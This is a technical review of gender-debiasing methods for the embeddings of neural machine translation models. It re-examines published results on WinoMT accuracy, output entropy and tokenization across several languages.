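The embeddings are the easiest part of a trained translation model to edit, since a developer can change the vector for "nurse" with linear algebra and no further training. In *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, Iluz, Elazar and colleagues (2024) edited the embeddings of OPUS-MT models that translate from English into German, Hebrew and Russian. They tried three methods developed earlier for word vectors and text classifiers: hard debiasing, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). On sentences that go against job stereotypes, the best combination raised average gender accuracy by almost six points and the worst lowered it by almost five.

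### Hard debiasing

Training places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, and the contexts of "nurse" and "she" overlap. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for a single direction in the vector space that captures this association. They took ten word pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. They subtracted each pair's midpoint from both of its word vectors, then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the results vary most. This direction, scaled to length one, is *g*.

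The next step, which they call neutralizing, removes *g* from every word on a list of words that should have no gender:

$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g = (I - gg^\top)\,w$$

The product *w* · *g* is the word's position along the gender direction, and it is zero for the new vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues then rescale the vector to length one.

Words such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" keep their gender but go through a second step, equalizing. If ν is the pair's average after removal of *g*, the two words become

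$$\nu \pm \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\;g$$

They now differ only along *g*, and "babysit", which has no component along *g*, is equally far from both.

On vectors trained on Google News, the method reduced the share of the top 150 she–he analogies that crowdworkers judged stereotypical from 19% to 6%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to…" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and scores on standard tests of word similarity stayed almost the same. These results were all for English, and Bolukbasi and colleagues left open how the method would apply to languages such as German, Hebrew and Russian, where most nouns have a grammatical gender.

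### INLP and LEACE

Hard debiasing relies on ten pairs that people thought of. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learn the directions from data instead. INLP starts with a set of words labelled by the gender they are associated with, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label. If the classifier's weights are the vector *a*, its decision depends only on *a* · *x*, so the following projection makes it useless:

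$$P = I - \frac{aa^\top}{a^\top a}$$

The projected vectors lie in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which it assigns zero. A new classifier can usually still predict gender from them to some extent, so INLP repeats the training and projection, removing one dimension each round, until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe, a widely used set of English word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling masculine from feminine words fell from 100% to 49.3%. They also checked whether INLP works better simply because it removes more directions. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while using the ten hand-picked pairs lowered it only to 80.7%.

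LEACE reaches the same goal in one step. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers trained in the usual ways can do no better than guessing exactly when the average vector is the same for every class. It is therefore enough to remove the difference δ between the feminine and the masculine average. Many edits do this, and LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance. With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, their formula reduces to

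$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where μ is the average of all the vectors. The fraction estimates how far gender has pushed this particular vector, taking into account how the coordinates vary together, and the formula takes that amount away along δ.

A simpler edit removes each embedding's component along δ, as hard debiasing does along *g*. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that this single projection prevents linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP do, and changes the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

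### The three edits on four words

The difference is easiest to see in two dimensions. The four points below come from an example by Belrose and colleagues, with occupations added for illustration. The first coordinate is 1 for hospital jobs and −1 for office jobs. The second coordinate is the first plus a gender association, which is 1 for "nurse" and "secretary" and −1 for "surgeon" and "manager".

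For hard debiasing, suppose the word pairs give *g* = (0.6, 0.8), which leans towards the hospital side because "she" occurs more often in texts about hospitals. For "nurse", *w* · *g* is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) from *w* leaves (−0.32, 0.24). This example omits the rescaling to length one.

INLP's first classifier separates the two groups with the line that has the widest margin. The classifier's weights are (−1, 1), so its score for a word is the second coordinate minus the first, which is positive for both feminine words and negative for both masculine ones.

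| Word | Original | Hard debiasing | INLP, one round | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Surgeon | (1, 0) | (0.64, −0.48) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Secretary | (−1, 0) | (−0.64, 0.48) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Manager | (−1, −2) | (0.32, −0.24) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | 0 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best linear guess at gender (%) | 100 | 100 | 75 | 50 |

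After hard debiasing, no word has any component along *g*, so the bias is gone by the method's own measure. But the second coordinate is still positive for "nurse" and "secretary" and negative for "surgeon" and "manager", so a classifier can still separate the two groups perfectly. Hard debiasing also moved the words further than the other two edits did.

One round of INLP leaves all four words on a diagonal line, where a classifier that labels everything above 1 as feminine gets three of them right. A second round would remove the only remaining dimension and put all four words at (0, 0). This would erase gender, but also the difference between hospitals and offices, and the mean squared change would be 3. The same kind of loss occurs in real embeddings, but it is less drastic because they have hundreds of dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues removed parts of speech from a language model,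 20 rounds of INLP eliminated 360 dimensions, while LEACE eliminated 17.

For LEACE, the formula comes down to subtracting the second coordinate minus the first from the second coordinate. That quantity is exactly the gender association. "Nurse" and "surgeon" end up in the same place, "secretary" and "manager" in another, and the difference between the workplaces survives. (Removing everything along δ would also have erased gender here, with a mean squared change of 2.)

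### What the edits leave behind

Real word vectors give results much like those in the hard-debiased column. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 words that were most strongly gendered before hard debiasing and grouped their edited vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the old genders 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 gendered words, and it recovered the old gender of 88.9% of 4,000 others, down from 98.3% before the edit.

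Removing the gender direction leaves most pairs of words about as similar as they were. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender, not the cause of it, so removing the direction mostly hides the bias.

INLP partly addresses this criticism. After 35 rounds, the clusters no longer matched gender at all. But a neural network with a single hidden layer still recovered gender from the vectors with 85.0% accuracy, and much of the bias in each occupation's neighbours remained. LEACE also protects only against linear classifiers. An encoder is a deep non-linear network, so editing its input in this way does not guarantee that it can no longer recover gender.

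Ravfogel and colleagues themselves pointed out another gap in the guarantee. Gender may be hidden in a dataset as a whole but still be easy to recover among nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) draws the same distinction for LEACE, which makes the averages equal over the whole dataset but not within each group.

These measurements may not predict bias in a system that uses the vectors. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020; published at ACL 2021) compared bias in word vectors with bias in several tasks and languages. They measured the vectors with WEAT, which tests whether one group of words, such as male names, is closer to career words than another group is. The two kinds of bias rose together only in very restricted settings. Often they were uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the researchers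 advised against using measures like WEAT to judge a model.

Later work has qualified this result without overturning it. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an embedding measure that had correlated strongly with task bias when both were computed on the same dataset, and found that the correlation disappeared (*r*² = 0.025) when the embedding measure came from a different dataset. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with WEAT word lists drawn from the task's own test data. Correlations were moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but close to zero for detecting hate speech. Even for pronouns, WEAT could underestimate the bias, according to the paper. WinoMT is partly based on the same pronoun sentences, so translation may be one of the better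 cases for such measures, but neither paper tested translation.

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019) had tested translation directly, in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*. They used debiased word vectors in an English-Spanish system and checked whether it translated "friend" as *amigo* or *amiga* in sentences of the form "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as a…". Every model was right almost 100% of the time with "him" and less often with "her". *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) describes the result as an improvement on some examples. These sentences are fairly easy to translate, since the pronoun and "friend" refer to the same person and there is no second occupation that the pronoun could refer to.

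### Nine places to edit and one difficult test

Iluz and colleagues used a harder test, made up of the 1,584 WinoMT sentences in which a person's gender goes against the stereotype for their job. In one, a lawyer looks into accusations against a cashier "because she needed to understand the case", which shows that the lawyer is a woman. They varied three things besides the debiasing method.

A developer can edit three tables in an encoder-decoder model: the encoder's input embeddings, the decoder's input embeddings and the decoder's output table, which produces the scores for the softmax. The words to edit are English in the encoder and German, Hebrew or Russian in the decoder, so native speakers translated the occupations and the ten gender pairs, replacing Mary and John with names that suit each language.

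Iluz and colleagues also tried editing three different sets of tokens. Editing every token in the vocabulary produced garbled translations, and they left those results out. The other two sets were all the occupations in a fixed list, including those that the tokenizer splits into pieces, and only the occupations that are a single token.

| Gender accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences (%) | German | Hebrew | Russian |
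|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 57.7 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| All listed occupations | 60.9 | 48.3 | 41.0 |
| Single-token occupations only | 61.9 | 48.4 | 41.2 |

The gains from editing single-token occupations are 4.2 points in German, 2.8 in Hebrew and 0.2 in Russian, or about 67, 44 and 3 more correct translations out of 1,584 sentences. Each figure is the best result among several combinations of method and table, chosen using the same sentences that produced the score. A gain of three sentences selected this way is no evidence that the edit helped in Russian.

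The averages over the three languages show how much the choice of table matters. Without an edit, the average is 48.1%.

| Edited table | Hard debiasing (%) | INLP (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder input | 49.6 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| Decoder input | 48.0 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Decoder output | 48.0 | 50.7 | 53.8 |

Hard debiasing helped only at the encoder input, where the gain was 1.5 points. INLP and LEACE hurt at the encoder input but helped in the decoder. LEACE achieved by far the best score, 53.8%, which amounts to about 90 more correct sentences per language.

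Some of these results are inconsistent. The best scores for each language on single-token occupations average 50.5%, which is below LEACE's 53.8%. According to a caption in the published version, the language-by-language results cover only hard debiasing and INLP, which explains most of the gap. The preprint does not mention this restriction. A small conflict remains because INLP at the decoder output averages 50.7%, and no single setting can average more than the best settings for each language. The paper's text also gives the German gain as 3.7 points, but the scores give 4.2. Neither discrepancy changes the overall findings.

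The more serious gap is that neither table breaks down LEACE's averages by language, so a reader cannot tell from them whether Russian also gained. Iluz and colleagues state that all their results are statistically significant, but the appendix lists separate tests only for hard debiasing, INLP and each of the three embedding tables. Those tests pool the languages. They also detect a change in either direction, and the most significant result among the three embedding tables is for the encoder input, where two of the methods made accuracy worse.

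### Is hard debiasing non-linear?

Iluz and colleagues say that INLP and LEACE work best at the end of the decoder, after all the non-linear layers, because they are linear, and that hard debiasing works at the start because it "employs a non-linear PCA component".

The original method does not support this explanation. It uses PCA only to find *g*, then neutralizes each vector by multiplying it by the matrix *I* − *gg*ᵀ, which is as linear as a projection in INLP. The non-linear steps in the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues are rescaling vectors to length one and equalizing pairs. If Iluz and colleagues kept the rescaling, it could matter at the decoder output, where a token's score depends on the length of its vector, but that is not the explanation they give.

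A more likely difference is how well each method finds the gender information. Hard debiasing removes what ten pairs have in common, while INLP and LEACE fit their edits to labelled words. That could explain why hard debiasing has almost no effect in the decoder, but not why the other two help there. The decoder scores a token by multiplying the token's vector by the network's current state. If *Arzt* and *Ärztin* both lose their gender component, the model has less information for choosing between them, and one would expect more errors with both women and men. Accuracy went up instead, and the paper does not explain how.

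### What the test sentences leave out

The choice of test sentences favours these methods. An edit that weakens the link between "mechanic" and men should help the model translate a female mechanic, and the same edit applied to "nurse" should help with a male nurse. The test includes both of these cases but leaves out the female nurse and the male mechanic, where the stereotype had been helping. In the previous section's illustration with invented numbers, removing all stereotypes made the model mistranslate the only woman it had translated correctly. Iluz and colleagues do not report accuracy on the stereotypical half of WinoMT, so their gains may overstate the effect on the whole set.

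They checked general translation quality with BLEU on 3,003 news sentences for German, 1,997 for Russian, and 1,000 sentences from TED talks for Hebrew. Hard debiasing and LEACE lowered BLEU slightly. INLP lowered it more, and the settings that improved gender accuracy also made translations worse. This is consistent with the algebra, since INLP removes a dimension in every round, along with anything else the model stored there, while LEACE makes the smallest edit needed to remove gender. But a small loss in BLEU is weak evidence that nothing else went wrong, because few sentences in a news test mention one of the edited occupations.

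### Occupations that are a single token

Word-vector methods assume that each word has one vector. A translation model may instead split "hairdresser" into "hair" and "dresser", each with its own vector, and editing those vectors also affects every other word that contains these pieces. Iluz and colleagues found that leaving the vectors of split occupation words unedited gave slightly better results, and suggest that the pieces do not hold the same gender information as the whole word.

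Iluz and colleagues use this to explain why the gains differ between languages. In the German model, 83% of the occupations are single tokens, compared with 65% in the Hebrew model and 59% in the Russian model. They attribute the low Russian share to the language's many case endings. The gains follow the same order, but the comparison covers only three languages, and the shares for Hebrew and Russian are close together while the gains are not.

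Earlier work by some of the same researchers suggests another interpretation. In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Iluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) collected German, Spanish and Hebrew translations of 40 occupations and counted the tokens OPUS-MT needs for each. Feminine forms usually took more tokens than masculine ones, and only a small portion of them were single tokens, so the 83% for German probably does not count feminine German forms equally with the rest. The more extra tokens the anti-stereotypical form needed, the further its accuracy fell below that of the stereotypical form, with correlations of about 0.4 in all three languages.

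This may be because tokenizers split rare words, which are hard to translate anyway, rather than because splitting a word makes it harder to produce. When Iluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues accounted for how often each form occurs in a sample of the training data, the number of tokens no longer had a significant effect on accuracy.

They then tested the idea by training only the embeddings of OPUS-MT for a few minutes on translations of "He is the…" and "She is the…" with equal numbers of men and women. In a second version, they first added every masculine and feminine occupation name to the vocabulary as a whole word, so the tokenizer would not split any of them.

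| Model | Gender accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, original | 62.2 | 9.6 | 12.5 | 31.4 |
| German, embeddings trained | 67.1 | −2.9 | 21.5 | 31.3 |
| German, whole words added | 67.8 | 1.1 | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Spanish, original | 56.3 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 42.8 |
| Spanish, embeddings trained | 58.9 | 10.9 | 20.0 | 42.0 |
| Spanish, whole words added | 58.0 | 14.0 | 18.2 | 38.3 |
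| Hebrew, original | 52.1 | 12.3 | 40.4 | 36.0 |
| Hebrew, embeddings trained | 54.0 | 7.8 | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| Hebrew, whole words added | 52.4 | 10.4 | 40.7 | 35.1 |

Training the embeddings on balanced examples raised accuracy by two to five points with almost no loss in BLEU. Adding whole words to the vocabulary raised accuracy by at most another 0.7 points, reduced it in Spanish and Hebrew, and lowered BLEU by up to 3.7 points. Keeping words whole did not help on its own. The share of single-token occupations may therefore predict how well an embedding edit works mainly because frequent words stay whole and also have better-trained vectors.

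The German model came to translate men and women about equally well, but ΔS rose from 12.5 to 21.5, so the improvement was concentrated in jobs that fit the stereotype. The training sentences used the same occupations as WinoMT, which makes the test easier than it would be with unfamiliar jobs.

The choice of tokenizer still has some effect when researchers train models from scratch. *Unmasking Biases* (2024) compared tokenizers for English-Catalan translation. BPE and the SentencePiece unigram tokenizer, two common statistical methods, gave higher gender accuracy when the context showed the gender. Morfessor, which tries to split words into meaningful parts, led to more feminine forms when the context didn't show the gender, though they were still a small percentage.

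### A human check of 184 translations

Automatic gender labels contain errors, which could account for a gain of two or three points. Iluz and colleagues therefore had the changed translations checked by hand for one setting, translation into Hebrew with hard debiasing of single-token occupations at the encoder input. They chose it because it changed more translations than the other methods did.

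Even so, 1,400 of the 1,584 translations did not change. Of the 184 that did, 32% (about 59 sentences) went from the wrong gender to the right one, and 3% (five or six) went from right to wrong. The other 65% (about 120) gave the person in question the same gender as before.

The net gain is about 53 sentences, or 3.4 points of accuracy. The automatic method had found corrections in 26% of the changed translations, or about 48 sentences, so it slightly underestimated the improvement. This is good evidence that hard debiasing corrects real errors in Hebrew, about ten for each one it introduces. But it covers only one language, one method, and sentences that go against the stereotype. The larger gains from LEACE had no such check.

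In some of the roughly 120 sentences where the gender of the person the pronoun refers to did not change, the other person's gender did. In "The salesperson talked to the auditor because she was worried about the audit", the salesperson kept the same gender, but the auditor went from masculine to feminine. Iluz and colleagues report this for 23% of the unaffected sentences, which is about 28 (or 42, if the percentage refers to all 184). This change is not an error, because the sentence does not specify the auditor's gender, and it does not affect gender accuracy.

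If the edit had only made the model pay more attention to "she", nothing should have changed for the auditor, to whom no pronoun refers. The auditor did change, which suggests that the edit also shifted the stereotype or the masculine default. Such a shift can alter a model's probabilities in many sentences without correcting the translation. Staliūnaitė and colleagues later measured hard-debiased OPUS-MT models and found that gender accuracy had changed by less than one point.

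## The same edit measured by accuracy and by output distribution

Iluz and colleagues evaluated only the translations their edited models produced. Staliūnaitė and colleagues applied hard debiasing to other OPUS-MT models and also measured how the models distributed probability over possible translations. They edited the encoder input vectors of single-token occupations in models that translate from English into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. Russian is the only WinoMT language the two studies share.

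Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe hard debiasing at the encoder input as the most effective approach in the earlier study. In that study, however, it raised accuracy by only 1.5 points on average, while LEACE in the decoder raised it by almost six. Their own results are therefore about a fairly weak edit.

### Accuracy on the two halves of WinoMT

These are the published results for unambiguous sentences, with COMET scores on general test sets as a check on translation quality:

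| English into | Gender accuracy before (%) | Gender accuracy after (%) | COMET before | COMET after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 67.95 | 68.13 | 84.90 | 84.86 |
| French | 64.27 | 64.79 | 83.56 | 83.55 |
| Ukrainian | 45.34 | 46.12 | 70.79 | 70.79 |
| Russian | 48.57 | 48.42 | 79.37 | 79.36 |

No accuracy changed by more than 0.8 points, and general quality stayed the same.

However, the "unambiguous" accuracies appear to cover only the stereotypical half of the unambiguous sentences. An appendix lists accuracy separately for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and the stereotypical figure is identical to the "unambiguous" one for every model and language. The overall accuracies show that "stereotypical" is the right label. The original Spanish model scored 67.95% on the 1,584 stereotypical sentences, 52.10% on the 1,584 anti-stereotypical ones and 33.96% on the remaining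 720. The weighted average of these matches the model's overall accuracy of 55.20%. If 67.95% were the accuracy on both halves, the overall figure would be 61.7%. The weighted average also reproduces the overall accuracy of all eight OPUS-MT models to within 0.01 points.

| English into | Stereotypical (%) | Anti-stereotypical (%) | Both halves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 67.95 → 68.13 | 52.10 → 52.95 | 60.0 → 60.5 |
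| French | 64.27 → 64.79 | 46.55 → 48.10 | 55.4 → 56.4 |
| Ukrainian | 45.34 → 46.12 | 34.20 → 34.15 | 39.8 → 40.1 |
| Russian | 48.57 → 48.42 | 33.27 → 33.38 | 40.9 → 40.9 |

This makes the two studies easier to reconcile. Iluz and colleagues tested only anti-stereotypical sentences, where weakening a stereotype should help, while the headline figures here come from stereotypical ones, where the stereotype already matches the correct gender. On the anti-stereotypical half, French gained 1.55 points, about the average that Iluz and colleagues found for this edit, and Spanish gained 0.85. Removing stereotypes could have made translations of the stereotypical half less accurate, which the earlier study did not test, but none of the four models lost more than 0.15 points there.

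### Which accuracy changes exceed chance

On 1,584 sentences, the stereotypical results amount to about three more correct translations in Spanish, eight in French and twelve in Ukrainian, and two fewer in Russian. The anti-stereotypical results amount to about 13 more in Spanish, 25 more in French, one fewer in Ukrainian and two more in Russian. (The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of sentences, so Staliūnaitė and colleagues may have left some out or averaged over several translations of each. The counts are approximate either way.)

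To compare two versions of one model on the same sentences, Iluz and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the sentences that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the edit had no real effect, either version would be equally likely to be the correct one on each of these sentences, and the net change in correct sentences would have a standard deviation equal to the square root of the number of such sentences. The standard error of a single accuracy score, which is 1.2 points for 68% on 1,584 sentences, is the wrong measure for this comparison.

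Staliūnaitė and colleagues don't report how many translations changed in correctness, or a significance test for the accuracy changes. As a rough guide, the edit changed the correctness of about 65 of 1,584 translations in the human check in Hebrew. With 65 changed translations, the standard deviation of the net change would be about eight. The French gain of 25 would then be three standard deviations, the Spanish gain of 13 would be 1.7, and no change on the stereotypical half would exceed 1.5. The French gain would remain significant at the 5% level even if the edit had changed the correctness of 160 translations. Of the eight changes, only the French gain is probably more than noise.

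Accuracy can also stay level while the translations change. Masculine forms of the occupation became 8.41% less common in Ukrainian, compared with 0.88% to 2.49% in the other languages, yet Ukrainian accuracy rose by only 0.4 points over both halves. The edit may have produced more feminine forms for men as well as for women, so that new errors offset most of the corrections.

### Log probability and surprisal

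The edit barely changed the most direct measure of probability, the log probability difference (Δlog prob), which compares correctly and wrongly gendered human translations. The published values were the same to two decimals before and after the edit in all four languages. Their scaling hides most changes, but the unscaled averages in the appendix hardly moved either. It is therefore too simple to say that the edit changed the models' probabilities but not their translations.

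The surprisal difference (ΔI), computed with similarity-sensitive entropy (S3E), seems to tell a different story. According to the published results, it improved in Spanish, French and Russian. The appendix, however, also lists the average surprisals behind these values, and recalculating ΔI from them removes the improvement:

| English into | Log probability of correct minus wrong | ΔI as published | ΔI from the listed surprisals |
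|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.08 → −0.18 | −0.10 → −0.13 | −0.13 → −0.13 |
| French | −1.99 → −1.89 | −0.04 → −0.08 | −0.07 → −0.07 |
| Ukrainian | −0.84 → −0.78 | −0.03 → −0.03 | −0.03 → −0.02 |
| Russian | 0.18 → 0.17 | 0.00 → −0.03 | −0.03 → −0.03 |

The most likely cause is that the rows are in the wrong order. The study also tested M2M100, a model that translates directly between any two of 100 languages. With the rows in the order original OPUS-MT, debiased OPUS-MT, M2M100, only three of the 12 published ΔI values match the listed surprisals. If the values are read in the order M2M100, original, debiased, 11 match and the other is off by 0.01.

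The surprisals themselves are probably labeled correctly. In French, the surprisal of the correct translations is 9.18 with both versions of OPUS-MT and 186.42 with M2M100, and two versions of one model should have similar values. If so, the apparent improvement in ΔI is mostly the difference between M2M100 and OPUS-MT, and the edit itself did not improve ΔI in any language.

The largest change in the unscaled log probabilities is in Spanish, and it favors the wrong translation. The correct translation was on average 8% more likely than the wrong one before the edit and 16% less likely afterwards. Both became more likely, but the wrong one increased more.

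All these comparisons use a small sample. Judging from the COMET averages that Staliūnaitė and colleagues report, only about 65 of their 100 human-translated sentences are unambiguous.

### What the correlation with accuracy validates

Staliūnaitė and colleagues validated ΔI by comparing it with gender accuracy across 16 combinations of four models and four languages. The fourth model was Tower+. Spearman's rank correlation is −1 if the combinations with higher accuracy always have lower ΔI, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

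| Measure | Correlation with accuracy on WinoMT | Correlation with accuracy on mGeNTE |
|---|---|---|
| ΔI with S3E | −0.84 | −0.40 |
| ΔI with semantic entropy | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| ΔI with gender entropy | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Δlog prob | 0.00 | −0.11 |

Only the −0.84 is statistically significant. An earlier version of the study, *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025), reported −0.78 for the 12 combinations without Tower+.

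This is good evidence that ΔI can distinguish a language in which models handle gender well from one in which they do not. Every model had higher accuracy and lower ΔI in Spanish and French than in Ukrainian and Russian. It is much weaker evidence that ΔI can detect the effect of an edit within one language. Correcting the order of the ΔI values changes which model has which score in each language, but the correlation stays almost the same, at −0.87. The correlation therefore cannot show that ΔI ranks an original model and its debiased version correctly.

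The correlation also did not hold on mGeNTE, a dataset of 1,500 sentences, half of them ambiguous, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues used for Spanish, German, Italian and Greek. mGeNTE pairs a gendered translation with one that avoids gender. For "the former Commissioner, Mr MacSharry", the Italian versions are *l'ex Commissario* and a longer phrase describing him as someone who had belonged to the Commission. Staliūnaitė and colleagues count the second as incorrect because the gender is known, but a reader would find it only a little roundabout. On this dataset, ΔI measures a preference between gendered and neutral wording, which may have little to do with choosing the right gender. The researchers also note that the sentences were not written to set stereotypes against context.

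Debiasing had no visible effect on accuracy there either. Out of 750 unambiguous sentences, the debiased models got two more right in Spanish, two fewer in German, the same number in Italian and one more in Greek.

### Entropy before and after the edit

Entropy changed far more than any other measure. The entropy difference (ΔH) should be negative because an unbiased model is less certain on ambiguous sentences.

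| English into | S3E, unambiguous | S3E, ambiguous | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.23 → 0.97 | 1.12 → 0.89 | 0.09 → 0.08 |
| French | 1.79 → 1.21 | 1.43 → 1.08 | 0.20 → 0.11 |
| Ukrainian | 1.96 → 1.98 | 2.16 → 2.15 | −0.10 → −0.09 |
| Russian | 1.56 → 1.05 | 1.68 → 0.97 | −0.08 → 0.08 |

On ambiguous sentences, entropy fell by 21% in Spanish, 24% in French and 42% in Russian. At face value, the edit made these models more certain where they should have stayed uncertain. ΔH still improved in French because entropy fell even more on the unambiguous sentences. In Spanish, entropy fell by about the same proportion on both kinds of sentence, so ΔH barely changed. In Russian, ΔH went from slightly negative to slightly positive, which is worse.

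Gender entropy, which considers only the gender of the translated noun, points in another direction:

| English into | Gender entropy, unambiguous | Gender entropy, ambiguous | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.21 → 0.24 | 0.13 → 0.16 | 0.38 → 0.33 |
| French | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.65 → 0.61 |
| Ukrainian | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.30 → 0.32 |
| Russian | 0.12 → 0.12 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.75 → 0.50 |

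By this measure, all four models became slightly less certain of the gender in ambiguous sentences, as they should. Semantic entropy on these sentences also rose in every language, including from 0.32 to 0.42 in Russian. The Russian model therefore shows the clearest improvement in gender entropy despite being the clearest failure on S3E.

The two results are compatible because S3E also responds to variation unrelated to the noun's gender. The edited models may have varied their wording or the gender of their verbs less, while varying the gender of the noun slightly more. Gender entropy is the better measure of whether the noun's gender became more balanced, and it improved only a little. An even split between masculine and feminine on every ambiguous sentence would give an entropy of 0.69, and no debiased model got above 0.16.

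It is also unclear which sentences count as ambiguous. For the accuracy figures, the ambiguous sentences are the 720 outside the two stereotype groups. Only 240 WinoMT sentences have a neutral pronoun, so the other 480 must specify a gender. The Russian accuracy on the 720 sentences, 33.24% before the edit and 33.33% after it, is consistent with this, since a model that translated every person as masculine would score exactly one third if a third of the people were men. The paper does not state whether the entropies use the same grouping. If they do, ΔH compares stereotypical sentences with a group in which two-thirds of the sentences have a clear gender.

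On mGeNTE, debiasing changed ΔH by at most 0.01 in Spanish, German and Greek, which is consistent with Staliūnaitė and colleagues' finding that it had no effect on entropy. In Italian, however, entropy on ambiguous sentences fell from 2.78 to 1.79, and ΔH rose from 0.04 to 0.19. This worsening is almost as large as the one in Russian on WinoMT, although the Italian model's gender accuracy did not change.

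### Separating the stereotype from other cues

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also estimated how much individual cues affect S3E. They divided each sentence's entropy by the average for its "he", "she" and "they" versions, which removes differences in length and vocabulary between sentences. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much a job stereotype, a personal name or an ambiguous pronoun raises or lowers this ratio. In an unbiased model, stereotypes should not change the ratio.

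The average size of the four coefficients for stereotypes fell from 0.12 to 0.08 in Spanish, from 0.34 to 0.23 in French and from 0.30 to 0.10 in Russian, but stayed at 0.11 in Ukrainian. Hard debiasing is meant to weaken stereotypes, and by this measure it worked best in Russian, where accuracy did not improve.

Debiasing reduced the effect of adding a name, as in "the mechanic Anne", in the Spanish and French models but increased it in the Ukrainian and Russian ones. Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that debiasing was partly effective. The results support this conclusion for stereotypes, but less so for names.

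The coefficient for ambiguity should be positive. It moved towards zero in Spanish, from −0.18 to −0.10, and in French, from −0.29 to −0.12. In Ukrainian it rose from 0.06 to 0.09. In Russian it fell from 0.35 to 0.13. Both this fall and the change in ΔH indicate that the Russian model lost some of its extra uncertainty on ambiguous sentences, but the coefficient stayed positive while ΔH changed sign.

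### One mechanic in four languages

The sentence about the mechanic who "called to inform someone" of a finished repair shows what these averages can hide. It has versions with "he", "she" and "they", and Staliūnaitė and colleagues sampled 128 translations of each.

Before the edit, every model translated "mechanic" as masculine in all samples with "he" and "they". With "she", the Spanish, French and Ukrainian models produced both genders, while the Russian model produced only masculine nouns. The edit raised the number of feminine translations with "she" from 43 to 55 in Spanish and from 72 to 128 in Ukrainian. The French and Russian results did not change notably.

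| S3E of the samples | "he" | "she" | "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.75 → 0.82 | 1.64 → 1.85 | 0.74 → 0.87 |
| French | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.53 → 0.56 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Ukrainian | 2.41 → 1.57 | 2.75 → 2.05 | 2.38 → 2.03 |
| Russian | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.37 |

The Spanish rise is too small to distinguish from chance. The feminine share rose 9.4 points, from 34% to 43%, but with 128 samples in each set, the standard error of that difference is about six points. Two sets of samples from the same unedited model would differ by at least 9.4 points about one time in eight.

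The Ukrainian change is far beyond chance, but it is hardly a success. With "they", the model made the mechanic masculine in all 128 samples before the edit and feminine in all 128 after it, though nothing in the sentence supports either choice. As with the auditor in Hebrew, this points to a shift in the masculine default or in the stereotype about mechanics, not to more attention to "she". Staliūnaitė and colleagues do not report how the debiased model translated the mechanic with "he", which would show whether the edit also made male mechanics feminine.

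Gender entropy does not detect the reversal with "they", because it is zero both before and after the edit. Staliūnaitė and colleagues write that ΔH with S3E flags such overuse of feminine forms as increased bias, but their numbers for this sentence do not support this. Before the edit, the two unambiguous versions had an average entropy of 2.58 and the ambiguous one 2.38, so ΔH was 0.08. Afterwards the values were 1.81 and 2.03, so ΔH was −0.11. By the study's standard, this drop means the model became less biased, even though it now made every such mechanic a woman.

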